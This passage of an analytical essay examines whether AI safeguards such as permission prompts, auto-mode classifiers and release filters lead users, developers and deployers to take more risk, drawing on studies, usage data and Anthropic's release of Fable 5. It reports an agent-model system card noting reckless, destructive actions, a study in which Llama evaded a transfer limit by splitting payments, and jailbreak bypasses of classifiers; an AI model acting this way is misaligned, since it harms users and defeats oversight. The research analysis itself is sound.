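Citations on AI answers are a different kind of safeguard because they protect readers only if readers check them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults and randomly varied whether the results had links to sources. Links increased people's trust in the answers by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. People also clicked more and spent longer on results with links, partly because there were links to click,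 but this extra activity evidently did not lead them to distrust answers with invalid links.

Most people may not check citations carefully enough to notice bad ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. When people checked citations that the experimenters had chosen at random, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations, so bad citations seem to reassure people only when they go unchecked.

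These studies also show why a questionnaire about trust can't replace a record of what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which labels on a flattering chatbot slightly reduced people's trust in it but not its effect on them. Yet only six of the 18 studies of people using AI advice that Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* examined whether people verified the advice, while all 18 examined whether people relied on it. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether an organisation's backing makes users of an AI adviser less watchful.

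Even a direct record of how often users check a safeguard can mislead without a baseline for how careful they were before. In a small study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), participants used a chatbot without and then with a panel that flagged sensitive information. Without the panel, eight made no visible effort to protect anything. With it, only one participant looked for sensitive details that it had missed. This looks like automation bias, but the panel did not make those eight careless, since they already were.

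### The experiment that would settle the question

To measure the offset, researchers would need to separate the effect of a safeguard from the effect of believing it is there. They could give everyone the same AI agent, choice of jobs and permission prompts, then randomly vary whether a filter is running and whether people believe one is. The table shows the four groups, with invented figures that assume believing in the filter leads people to act in ways that raise harm by 80%.

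| Filter | What people believe | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No filter | 50 |
| On | No filter | 10 |
| On | Filter running | 18 |
| Off | Filter running | 90 |

The hidden filter cuts harms from 50 to 10, a reduction of 40 with no change in belief. The visible filter cuts them only to 18, a reduction of 32, so the offset is 20% (1 − 32 ÷ 40). The last group shows how much harm believing in a filter causes when there isn't one.

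Over a longer trial, people with a hidden filter might become careless too, because they see fewer accidents. The harm in that group would then no longer show how much the filter helps when behaviour stays the same. Researchers could instead estimate that benefit by running the filter afterwards on the recorded actions of people who never had one, much as Anthropic ran its classifier on the commands its testers had seen. Comparing that estimate with the harm in the hidden-filter group would separate carelessness caused by seeing fewer accidents from carelessness caused by knowing about the filter.

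Telling people that a filter is running when it isn't would be acceptable only in a simulation where nothing can go wrong. An honest alternative is to tell some people that they have a 90% chance of having a filter and others that the chance is 10%, then assign filters with those odds. Each group would then include people with and without a filter who had been told the same thing.

Keeping the prompts the same matters because switching to auto mode both adds a filter and removes interruptions, so a change in behavior could reflect risk compensation, relief from fatigue, or both. A separate arm of the trial could reduce the prompts without adding a filter.

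A better experiment would also let participants choose how many jobs to delegate and how much access to grant, with more pay for finishing more work and less pay for any harm. In Yan's experiment, the assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone, so people could not respond to a safeguard by delegating more, which is the response most likely to make a filter backfire. Researchers would record participants' choices, the share of planted dangers they caught, and the total harm.

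The same design could test other safeguards. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of programmers who use AI agents, proposes that people who watch an agent and interrupt it when necessary read its approval requests less closely. Researchers could test this hypothesis by randomly giving some programmers a live view of the agent and a stop button.

No published experiment appears to have varied an AI safeguard's presence and its visibility separately in this way. The number of participants needed is not an obvious obstacle. Suppose that people catch 14% of planted dangers, as Anthropic's testers did, and that believing a filter is in place halves this to 7%. With one planted danger per person, researchers would need about 300 people in each of four groups for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The total of 1,200 is only slightly more than Anthropic recruited.

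## Usage records and surveys of people who work with coding agents

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence from real work is Anthropic's usage records for Claude Code, which cover hundreds of thousands of people working on their own projects, with their own files at risk. Because these people chose their own settings, it is hard to tell from the records what a safeguard caused. The records do show that many users had stopped approving individual actions before auto mode existed, so they had less caution left for it to reduce.

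### Less approval with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, when it still asked for approval by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Anthropic attributes the rise mainly to growing trust, and automation complacency would produce the same curve. A change in which users remain in the data might also produce it. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Suppose a fifth of new users always skip approval and the rest never do. If those who skip it are 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40% of the users who get that far, double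 their original share, without anyone changing their habits.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions (a turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop). Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of AI systems wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. The higher interruption rate is some evidence against a decline in attention, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder jobs.

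Interrupting an agent is a poor substitute for approving its commands beforehand when a command can delete a folder in less than a second. Most interruptions also don't seem to be about danger. The most common reasons were that the agent needed technical context or corrections (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 developers in which 65% said they intervene when an agent misunderstands the task, but only 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

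The longest turns also grew longer. In October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

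Outside Claude Code, Anthropic sampled almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% of those in the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that people were careless with difficult work. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. These figures rely on a model's classifications, which tended to overestimate human involvement.

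People were also giving agents more consequential work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent operating software, such as deploying it or configuring live systems, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, about five for novices and twelve for experts.

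If actions in operating sessions are three times as likely to be dangerous as other actions, the shift toward them was enough to raise the average danger by about 11%. Auto mode did not exist for most of those months. A researcher who compared users before and after a new filter could easily mistake a trend like this for risk compensation.

### Care that users had already given up

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts by the summer of 2026, up from the 93% it had reported earlier that year. Neither figure proves that users had stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which shows that they push back when they have an opinion. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the comparison doesn't show how closely they read the prompts.

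Users' settings are clearer evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can carry out almost any command.

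As the debate over Trammell's model brought out, safety measures can make people bolder only where they were holding back. A user who bypasses every prompt has no approval decisions left to make carelessly. Suppose 100 sessions each contain one dangerous command, and 25 of those sessions bypass checks. All 25 commands in those sessions run. If users in the other 75 sessions block 13.6% of the commands, as Anthropic's testers did, they stop about ten and let 65 through. Human approval therefore prevents about ten harms, so at most about ten more would occur if everyone stopped reading the prompts. A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands would let through only 11 of the 100, even if nobody read the prompts.

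This applies only to care over prompts. Users who bypass prompts may still read the finished code, keep backups, or refuse to let the agent near a live database, and a filter could lead them to relax any of these habits. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the bypassed sessions ran inside a sandbox. In some of those that did, users may have stopped reading prompts because the sandbox protected them, which would already be risk compensation.

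### More work and longer runs

Among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Keen and productive programmers may have been the first to switch, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. If it did, and dangerous actions rose in proportion, the number of planted commands that the classifier missed in the tester experiment would rise from 116 to 145. Testers missed 910, so the 29 extra misses would offset about 4% of the classifier's advantage over them.

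*Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude also works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default (Vorwerck, 2026). This figure doesn't measure how much more work users delegate. If an agent used to stop every ten minutes during a 90-minute job and now finishes without stopping, it works nine times as long between interruptions on the same job.

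Some users delegate work that they would not have delegated before they had a safeguard. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro hated approving prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them, and one engineer, Kai Zhou, had even begun building his own filter. Auto mode, a safeguard, removed the company's reason for holding back. Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, and he said that only auto mode makes this possible. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, a manager said that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours.

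These accounts are better evidence of cause than the pull-request figure, because the people involved explain why they changed. But Anthropic selected them to promote its product, so they don't show how common such changes are.

The same users relaxed their checks selectively, as sensible users of a good filter would, and kept checking where a mistake could do serious harm. Zhou goes back to approving actions when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, verifies each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure.

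### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm that agents did in real use with manual approval and with auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Agents did harm at least that severe, without an explicit request from the user, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

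Unlike the tester experiment, this comparison counts harm after users have adapted to auto mode. If users had become careless enough within each session to cancel auto mode's benefit, such a gap in its favour would be unexpected. However, the gap could have other causes.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 sessions in each mode do serious harm, and that the safety system flags all 10. If it flags 159 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 417 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally harmful. The system might well flag more auto-mode sessions, because longer runs contain more actions that could trigger a flag. If it flags fewer, the true gap is wider. Anthropic gives no count of flagged sessions for either mode.

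Users also choose the mode, and their choice may depend on how dangerous the task is. If many of them, like Kunsman, switch from auto mode to manual approval when they work on live systems, manual sessions will carry more opportunities for serious harm. Auto mode would then look safer even if its classifier did nothing. If the most careful people kept manual approval, however, auto mode could look more dangerous than it is.

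Anthropic could run a better study with data it probably already has. In August 2026 it changed the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. It could compare how harm per session changed in the two groups, much as Cohen and Einav used differences in when seat-belt laws took effect. The comparison should include everyone on a plan, even those who switched back to manual approval, because excluding them would reintroduce self-selection.

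### How much more could users delegate?

For a user who replaces manual approval with a classifier, total harm stays the same if delegation grows by this factor:

break-even growth = share of dangerous actions that passed before ÷ share that pass now

The tester experiment gave a factor of about 7.8. The table gives the corresponding factors for other reviewers and for the 17% miss rate that Anthropic found on real cases.

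| Review before the switch | Dangerous actions that passed | Break-even if the classifier misses 11% | Break-even if it misses 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, checks bypassed | 100% | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Testers on average | 86% | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Reviewer who catches half | 50% | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Reviewer who catches 95% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.29 |

A figure below 1 means that harm rises as soon as the user switches checks. The reviewer who catches 95% would have to cut delegation by more than half to be as safe as before. The rise in harm comes from replacing a better check with a worse one, so it is not risk compensation.

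The flagged sessions give a lower break-even of about 2.6 (6.3 ÷ 2.4). This figure already includes the effect of longer runs and riskier jobs within a session, so it applies only to growth in the number of sessions. It also assumes, without firm support, that the safety system flags the same share of sessions in both modes and that users of the two modes do similar work.

A 25% increase in pull requests is well below either limit, but delegation could have grown by more, because an agent that runs experiments all night may take thousands of actions for each pull request. If actions per pull request tripled, total delegation would be 3.75 times as high. The average tester would still be safer than before, but a reviewer who used to catch half of all dangerous actions and now relies on a classifier that misses 17% would be less safe.

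The number of dangerous actions a person delegates depends on both how many actions they delegate and how likely each one is to be dangerous. Someone who delegates 2.8 times as many actions, each 2.8 times as likely to be dangerous, delegates about 7.8 times as many dangerous actions, which is the limit. To find out how close real users are to it, Anthropic would need to count the actions that the same people delegated before and after switching, and grade how dangerous those actions were.

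### What developers say about their own caution

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% said they were more likely to do so when safeguards constrained risky actions.

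Most developers say that protection makes them more permissive, which is good evidence of a motive for risk compensation. The same permission is less dangerous inside a sandbox, so this isn't evidence that they are making a mistake. The survey didn't ask how much more they would allow, so it can't show how much of the added safety their permissiveness offsets. Developers responded more strongly to isolation, perhaps because they trust a boundary they set up themselves more than a filter whose decisions they can't see. However, they were choosing from a list, and the wording may have affected their answers.

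Safeguards may encourage people both to grant more requests and to check them less. Three of the interviewees said they watch the agent less closely when it works in a controlled environment. One survey respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to give them constant attention.

People may be less careful than they think. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. If the careful readers caught 95% of dangerous commands and everyone else caught none, the group would catch about 45%, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The testers were different people in an artificial setting, so this doesn't prove that the respondents misjudged themselves. But a third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues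 think the true share is probably higher.

Respondents also said that they pay more attention to riskier requests. About three-quarters say they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% say they would never give it access to sensitive data. If they do behave this way, they are becoming less careful mostly about harmless requests, and so lose little protection.

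*From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 64% of its 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. They were somewhat more careful with secrets and other sensitive files, which 21% often let agents read without close review, than with the internet and connected tools, which 36% often let agents access without close review. But developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved most types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

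Developers who were careful in one task were not reliably careful in another. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A researcher who measured the offset only by checking whether people still read the code would therefore miss a decline in how carefully they handle commands that don't show up in the code.

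Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

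The survey is also a partial test of risk compensation. If safeguards make developers bolder, those who use more safeguards should give their agents more autonomy. The researchers found no significant link between safeguards and autonomy in any of the 110 combinations of a safeguard and a type of work they tested. But cautious developers probably use more safeguards and also grant less autonomy, which could hide an effect of the safeguards. The researchers could also have missed a weak link, because they ran so many tests on about 200 people.

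When the researchers asked developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, developers said in over half of the responses that they wanted agents whose actions they could limit, observe or undo. Developers therefore expect safeguards to lead them to grant more autonomy, even though the researchers found no sign in the survey that existing safeguards were doing so.

### Lapses that people notice only afterwards

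Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it properly. One described checking the system's work at first, then handing the job over once it seemed to be doing well. Another gave an agent a task and scrolled through YouTube while it worked. Some knew they were doing this, including one who called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness and another who said they did it only with low-stakes work.

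Others didn't realise at the time that they were being less careful. One participant said that when busy they might not notice, and another started checking properly again only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Self-reports therefore probably underestimate carelessness.

In these accounts, repeated success led people to check less, even without a new safeguard. This complacency would probably have continued among Claude Code users if auto mode had never appeared. But a filter could make it worse. One user started paying attention again because the invented article was a visible mistake. A filter that blocks most of an agent's mistakes before users see them also removes most of these reminders to check.

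### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when oversight fails, using 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses not yet exploited. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover from the damage, 40% involved some permanent loss.

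In 80 of the 290 reports (28%), one contributing cause was that the user had let the agent act without approval. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with checks bypassed. If the same were true of all the products in the reports, sessions without approval would be only slightly overrepresented. The comparison is rough, because the reports cover 13 products over an earlier period, and people are more likely to publicise a dramatic loss than a small one. We can't tell from these reports how much danger the missing approvals added without knowing how much work agents did in each mode.

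In 31 reports, the user got a prompt that didn't contain enough information for a good decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine when the dangerous code is inside the script, so even a careful reader would probably approve it. Users who stop reading such prompts therefore lose little protection.

Some users removed a safeguard because it got in their way. Sandboxes blocked legitimate tests and builds, and the agents' software then offered to rerun the failed commands outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers led people to turn the sandbox off altogether. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

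People can disable a safeguard because it blocks harmless work without feeling any safer than before, so correcting their beliefs about the danger might not stop them. They have less reason to disable a safeguard that rarely blocks harmless work. This supports using the second stage of auto mode's classifier, which reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. The extra misses are worth accepting if a stricter classifier would lead enough users to go back to working without any check.

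## What developers and deployers do when safeguards are available

A developer's decision to release a model and a deployer's decision to use it affect far more people than one programmer's choice of how closely to watch an AI agent. They are also harder to study. A company releases a given model only once, so nobody can observe what it would have done without safeguards. The best substitute is the company's written reasons for its decision. Anthropic wrote down its reasons in 2026, when it withheld one model in April for lack of adequate safeguards and released another of the same class in June.

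### From restricted access to general release

In April, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. It gave the model to about 50 partners, who used it to find flaws in important software as part of Project Glasswing. Anthropic said that before a wider release it had to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to try them on a less risky model. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted this condition, thought the restriction was reasonable.

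On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general access. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release".

Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. The main difference is that when Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, normally answers instead. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest users effectively got Mythos 5.

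*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic launched without waiting to see how far the Institute would get.

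Anthropic also wrote that it had deliberately made the filters too broad so that it could launch sooner. By its own account, it did this by blocking more harmless requests rather than accepting more risk.

These documents are unusually good evidence that safeguards changed a developer's behaviour, because Anthropic named safeguards as the condition for release before it met that condition. The safeguards may not have been the only cause. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which gave it a commercial reason to release quickly.

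### Did the release raise the risk?

One reading is that the safeguards worked as intended, because they let the public use a much more capable model for ordinary work while sending most dangerous requests to a model that was already public. Another is that they led Anthropic to make a more dangerous model available to hundreds of millions of people, behind filters that will sometimes fail. The two readings compare the release with different alternatives.

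As a made-up example, suppose dishonest or careless people at the partner organisations make 10 dangerous requests a year, and the public would make 100,000.

| Who has access | Dangerous requests | Share that pass | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners only | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Public, no filter | 100,000 | 100% | 100,000 |
| Public, filter that stops 99.9% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The filter prevents 99,900 dangerous answers compared with an unfiltered public release, but the filtered release still produces 100 more than restricted access would. The filter would have to stop at least 99.99% of dangerous requests to keep that increase to 10 or fewer.

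Anthropic had already refused to release the model unfiltered, so restricted access is the fairer baseline for the first months. That baseline becomes less fair as rivals catch up, because once a criminal can get a similar model without safeguards elsewhere, getting past Fable's filters adds little to what they can do.

The harm from a dangerous answer also depends on whether the user could have got it elsewhere. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

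This bypass therefore gave attackers almost nothing new, although that finding comes from the company whose product was suspended. By the time the government lifted its controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. One minor bypass is weak evidence about how often a serious one would succeed.

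Fable's new classifiers also don't address some dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. A classifier that looks for dangerous topics would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong database. General release also gave a misaligned model two more ways to do harm, by undermining research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment as very low and considers the model about as well behaved as Opus 4.8. If Anthropic is right, people who switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable got a more capable model that behaves about as well.

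Two of Anthropic's risk ratings for Fable 5 seem to conflict, and neither isolates the risk that the release added. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the model's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. Three days earlier, the company had judged the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons to be low, "but higher than for any previous model". The earlier rating covers the model's development as well as its release, and it includes the chance that a well-resourced state steals the weights. Filters cannot prevent such a theft, and keeping the model private would not rule it out.

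To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know how many dangerous answers got through, how much more each one helped than an answer from Opus 4.8 or a rival's model, and what people would have used if Anthropic had held Fable back. Anthropic can study the first two because it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days. But a random sample could easily miss the rarest and worst cases. If reviewers found no serious misuse in 100,000 sessions, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000, or 3,000 cases in 100 million sessions.

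Evidence about Anthropic's standard for release would help too. If the company had set a maximum miss rate in April and the filters met it in June, that would support the first reading. If the acceptable rate rose as the launch approached, that would suggest that having filters made the company more willing to take risks. In its announcements, Anthropic described the standard only in words such as "robust enough".

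Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's filters were built to block. The company may have become less cautious after months without a disaster, or it may have been narrowing overly broad filters, as it had promised at launch.

### Choosing a riskier model because a filter surrounds it

A deployer can respond to a filter by buying a cheaper, riskier model. Suppose 1% of model A's actions and 5% of model B's are dangerous, each dangerous action that isn't caught costs the deployer $5, and B is $100 cheaper per 1,000 actions. Without a filter, B takes 40 more dangerous actions than A per 1,000. These cost $200, which is more than the $100 saved, so the deployer chooses A. With a filter that catches 90% of dangerous actions, only four more get through with B than with A. These cost $20, so the deployer switches to B.

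The deployer started with 10 harms and now has five. If it had kept A, it would have had one. The switch therefore offsets 44% of the filter's benefit (1 − 5 ÷ 9), even though the deployer knows exactly how well the filter works.

It is much less clear whether companies do this. The attack tests that Anthropic commissioned on Claude and OpenAI models suggest that such a switch could be harmful, but they don't show that any customer made one. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a consultancy's guide for buyers, sets out Fable's price, filters and data retention side by side. It gives useful advice on what to weigh, but its figures on the filters come from Anthropic, and it doesn't show what buyers chose. Public evidence on this point is little more than vendors' tests, advice and anecdotes.

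Deployers may not think carefully before switching to a cheaper model and relying on a filter. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. Without such a list, a company can't tell whether a filter covers the cheaper model's particular weaknesses, and it might switch just because it has a filter.

Strict safeguards can also drive customers towards less protected models. Developers who connect to Fable through its programming interface get a refusal when a request triggers a classifier, unless they have set up a fallback. Some may send the blocked work to another company's model. Business customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, a rule that the company admits has "real costs for us with customers". When customers leave for these reasons, the safeguards protect fewer people, even though those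 customers have not become more willing to take risks.

To measure how filters affect model choice, researchers would need companies' purchasing records from before and after they bought a filter, along with robustness scores for the models those companies considered. They could compare these with records from companies that never bought a filter to see how much of any change in model choice was due to falling prices or better models.

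### What a test of the whole system can hide

A deployer that tests a model only with its filter switched on may not notice how often the model attempts something dangerous. Suppose that 1% of model A's actions and 5% of model B's are dangerous, and that the filter misses 2% of dangerous actions. In a test of 1,000 actions, the deployer should expect 0.2 harms from A and one from B. B has a 37% chance of causing no harm during the test and looking as safe as A. If the deployer also counted blocked attempts, it would see about 10 from A and 50 from B.

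If an attacker gets around the filter, or a user switches it off because it blocks legitimate work, B causes five times as much harm as A.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley tested Llama 3.1 in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting payments to get around it. When the model could only give advice, it never recommended breaking the rules. When it could make transfers itself and had to do some arithmetic first, the rates were 82% for attempted violations and 41% for completed ones.

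The attempt rate comes from a set-up in which software blocked forbidden transfers, and the completion rate comes from one in which the software let them through. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't show that the guardrail stopped half of the attempts. With nothing blocked, a model with the same tendencies should have had a completion rate of about 82%.

The way the runs were counted may explain this. The researchers describe 50 runs in each set-up but appear to calculate these rates out of 100. If the model tried to break the rules in 41 of the 50 runs in each set-up, there would have been 82 violations in 100 runs. The 41 in the runs without a guardrail would have taken effect, and the guardrail would have stopped the other 41. Someone who looked only at completed transfers in the guarded runs would then have seen no violations, even though the model attempted them in about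 four out of five runs.

Real filters are less reliable than this one, which the researchers designed to detect every violation. In one unguarded run, the model split a $2,000 payment into two transfers of $1,000, and a filter that checked only the size of each transfer would have allowed both. The attempt rates may not carry over to current models. The study used two older open models and a single task, with requests written to put pressure on the rules.

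Anthropic avoids the basic problem by testing both versions of its model. It used Mythos 5, without the extra safeguards, to measure underlying capabilities, and Fable 5 to measure what the public would get. For many of its weapons tests, it also removed the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Under Anthropic's policy, if existing protections keep the risk low, the company may analyse in less detail whether a model has passed a danger threshold, because the answer matters less to the overall risk. For instance, Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, so it applied the protections as though the model had.

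Assuming the worst is a sensible way to handle that uncertainty, and Anthropic still ran many tests in this area. But if the safeguards fail, the company may know less about the danger they were containing. This is some documentary evidence that safeguards can substitute for analysis of the model, but it doesn't show that Anthropic tested Fable too little.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues) criticises testing a system's parts separately. It argues that safety depends on how people, organisations and software interact in use, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. For example, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed.

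A hospital would repeat this mistake if it relied on a developer's test scores for a filter. A filter that reliably blocks requests for help with hacking may not stop an agent from entering the wrong dose. Kroll and colleagues chose their cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases can't show how often evidence from one setting misleads people in another, but they are a good reason for a deployer to run its own tests.

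A deployer can test the complete system with its own staff and tasks and still count the model's attempts by recording every action, whether or not a safeguard blocks it.

### When a human reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Governments often allow an algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, and that the promise of oversight lends legitimacy to algorithms that agencies should not be using. Officials get a false sense of security, while vendors and agencies can blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

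One of Green's examples is *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which a defendant objected to a judge's use of a risk score in sentencing. The state's supreme court allowed such scores partly because judges could use their discretion. If judges can't tell when a score is wrong, their discretion protects defendants much less than the court supposed.

Suppose an agency will adopt an algorithm only if, after human review, fewer than 2% of applicants are wrongly denied benefits. The algorithm on its own wrongly denies 5%. Officials assume that reviewers will catch 80% of these mistakes, which would leave 1%, so they approve it. If the reviewers actually catch 20%, the rate is 4%, and the agency has adopted a system it would have rejected had it known.

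This is a form of risk compensation based on a mistaken belief, and it can happen even if reviewers remain just as careful. But Green gives stronger evidence that oversight is weak than that it affects adoption. Agencies under pressure to cut costs might have bought the same algorithms without an oversight rule. Researchers could test for the effect by comparing jurisdictions where such rules took effect at different times, as they did with seat-belt laws. Whether adoption increases risk also depends on what the algorithm replaces. If staff working alone had wrongly denied 6% of applicants, a rate of 4% with the algorithm would still be an improvement.

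People sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. Green cites a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child-welfare staff overrode many of the mistaken risk scores from a faulty system. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight can work if an organisation assigns it deliberately, gives overseers the time and power to intervene, and measures whether harm falls. They agree with Green that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for harm they can't prevent.

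Their reply supports a more careful use of human review, but not a policy that merely requires a person to be present. Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. The argument remains relevant to current policy because *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

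### Whether a safeguard can reduce a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act, whose requirements take effect in stages, imposes duties on companies that provide or deploy high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must first reduce risks through the system's design, as far as is technically feasible, and then add controls for the risks that remain. They must test the system against measures defined in advance before putting it on the market. They must also design it so that people can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

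Adding a filter or a reviewer does not remove these duties. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate the model itself, including with adversarial tests, so a good result from testing only the filtered product would not be enough.

A safeguard can reduce a company's duties further by keeping a system outside a rule altogether. The EU's data protection law restricts important decisions that rest *solely* on automated processing. Green points out that an agency may escape the restriction by having a person nominally review each decision. European regulators have said that token review does not count, but a signature on a form may not show whether the reviewer considered the decision carefully.

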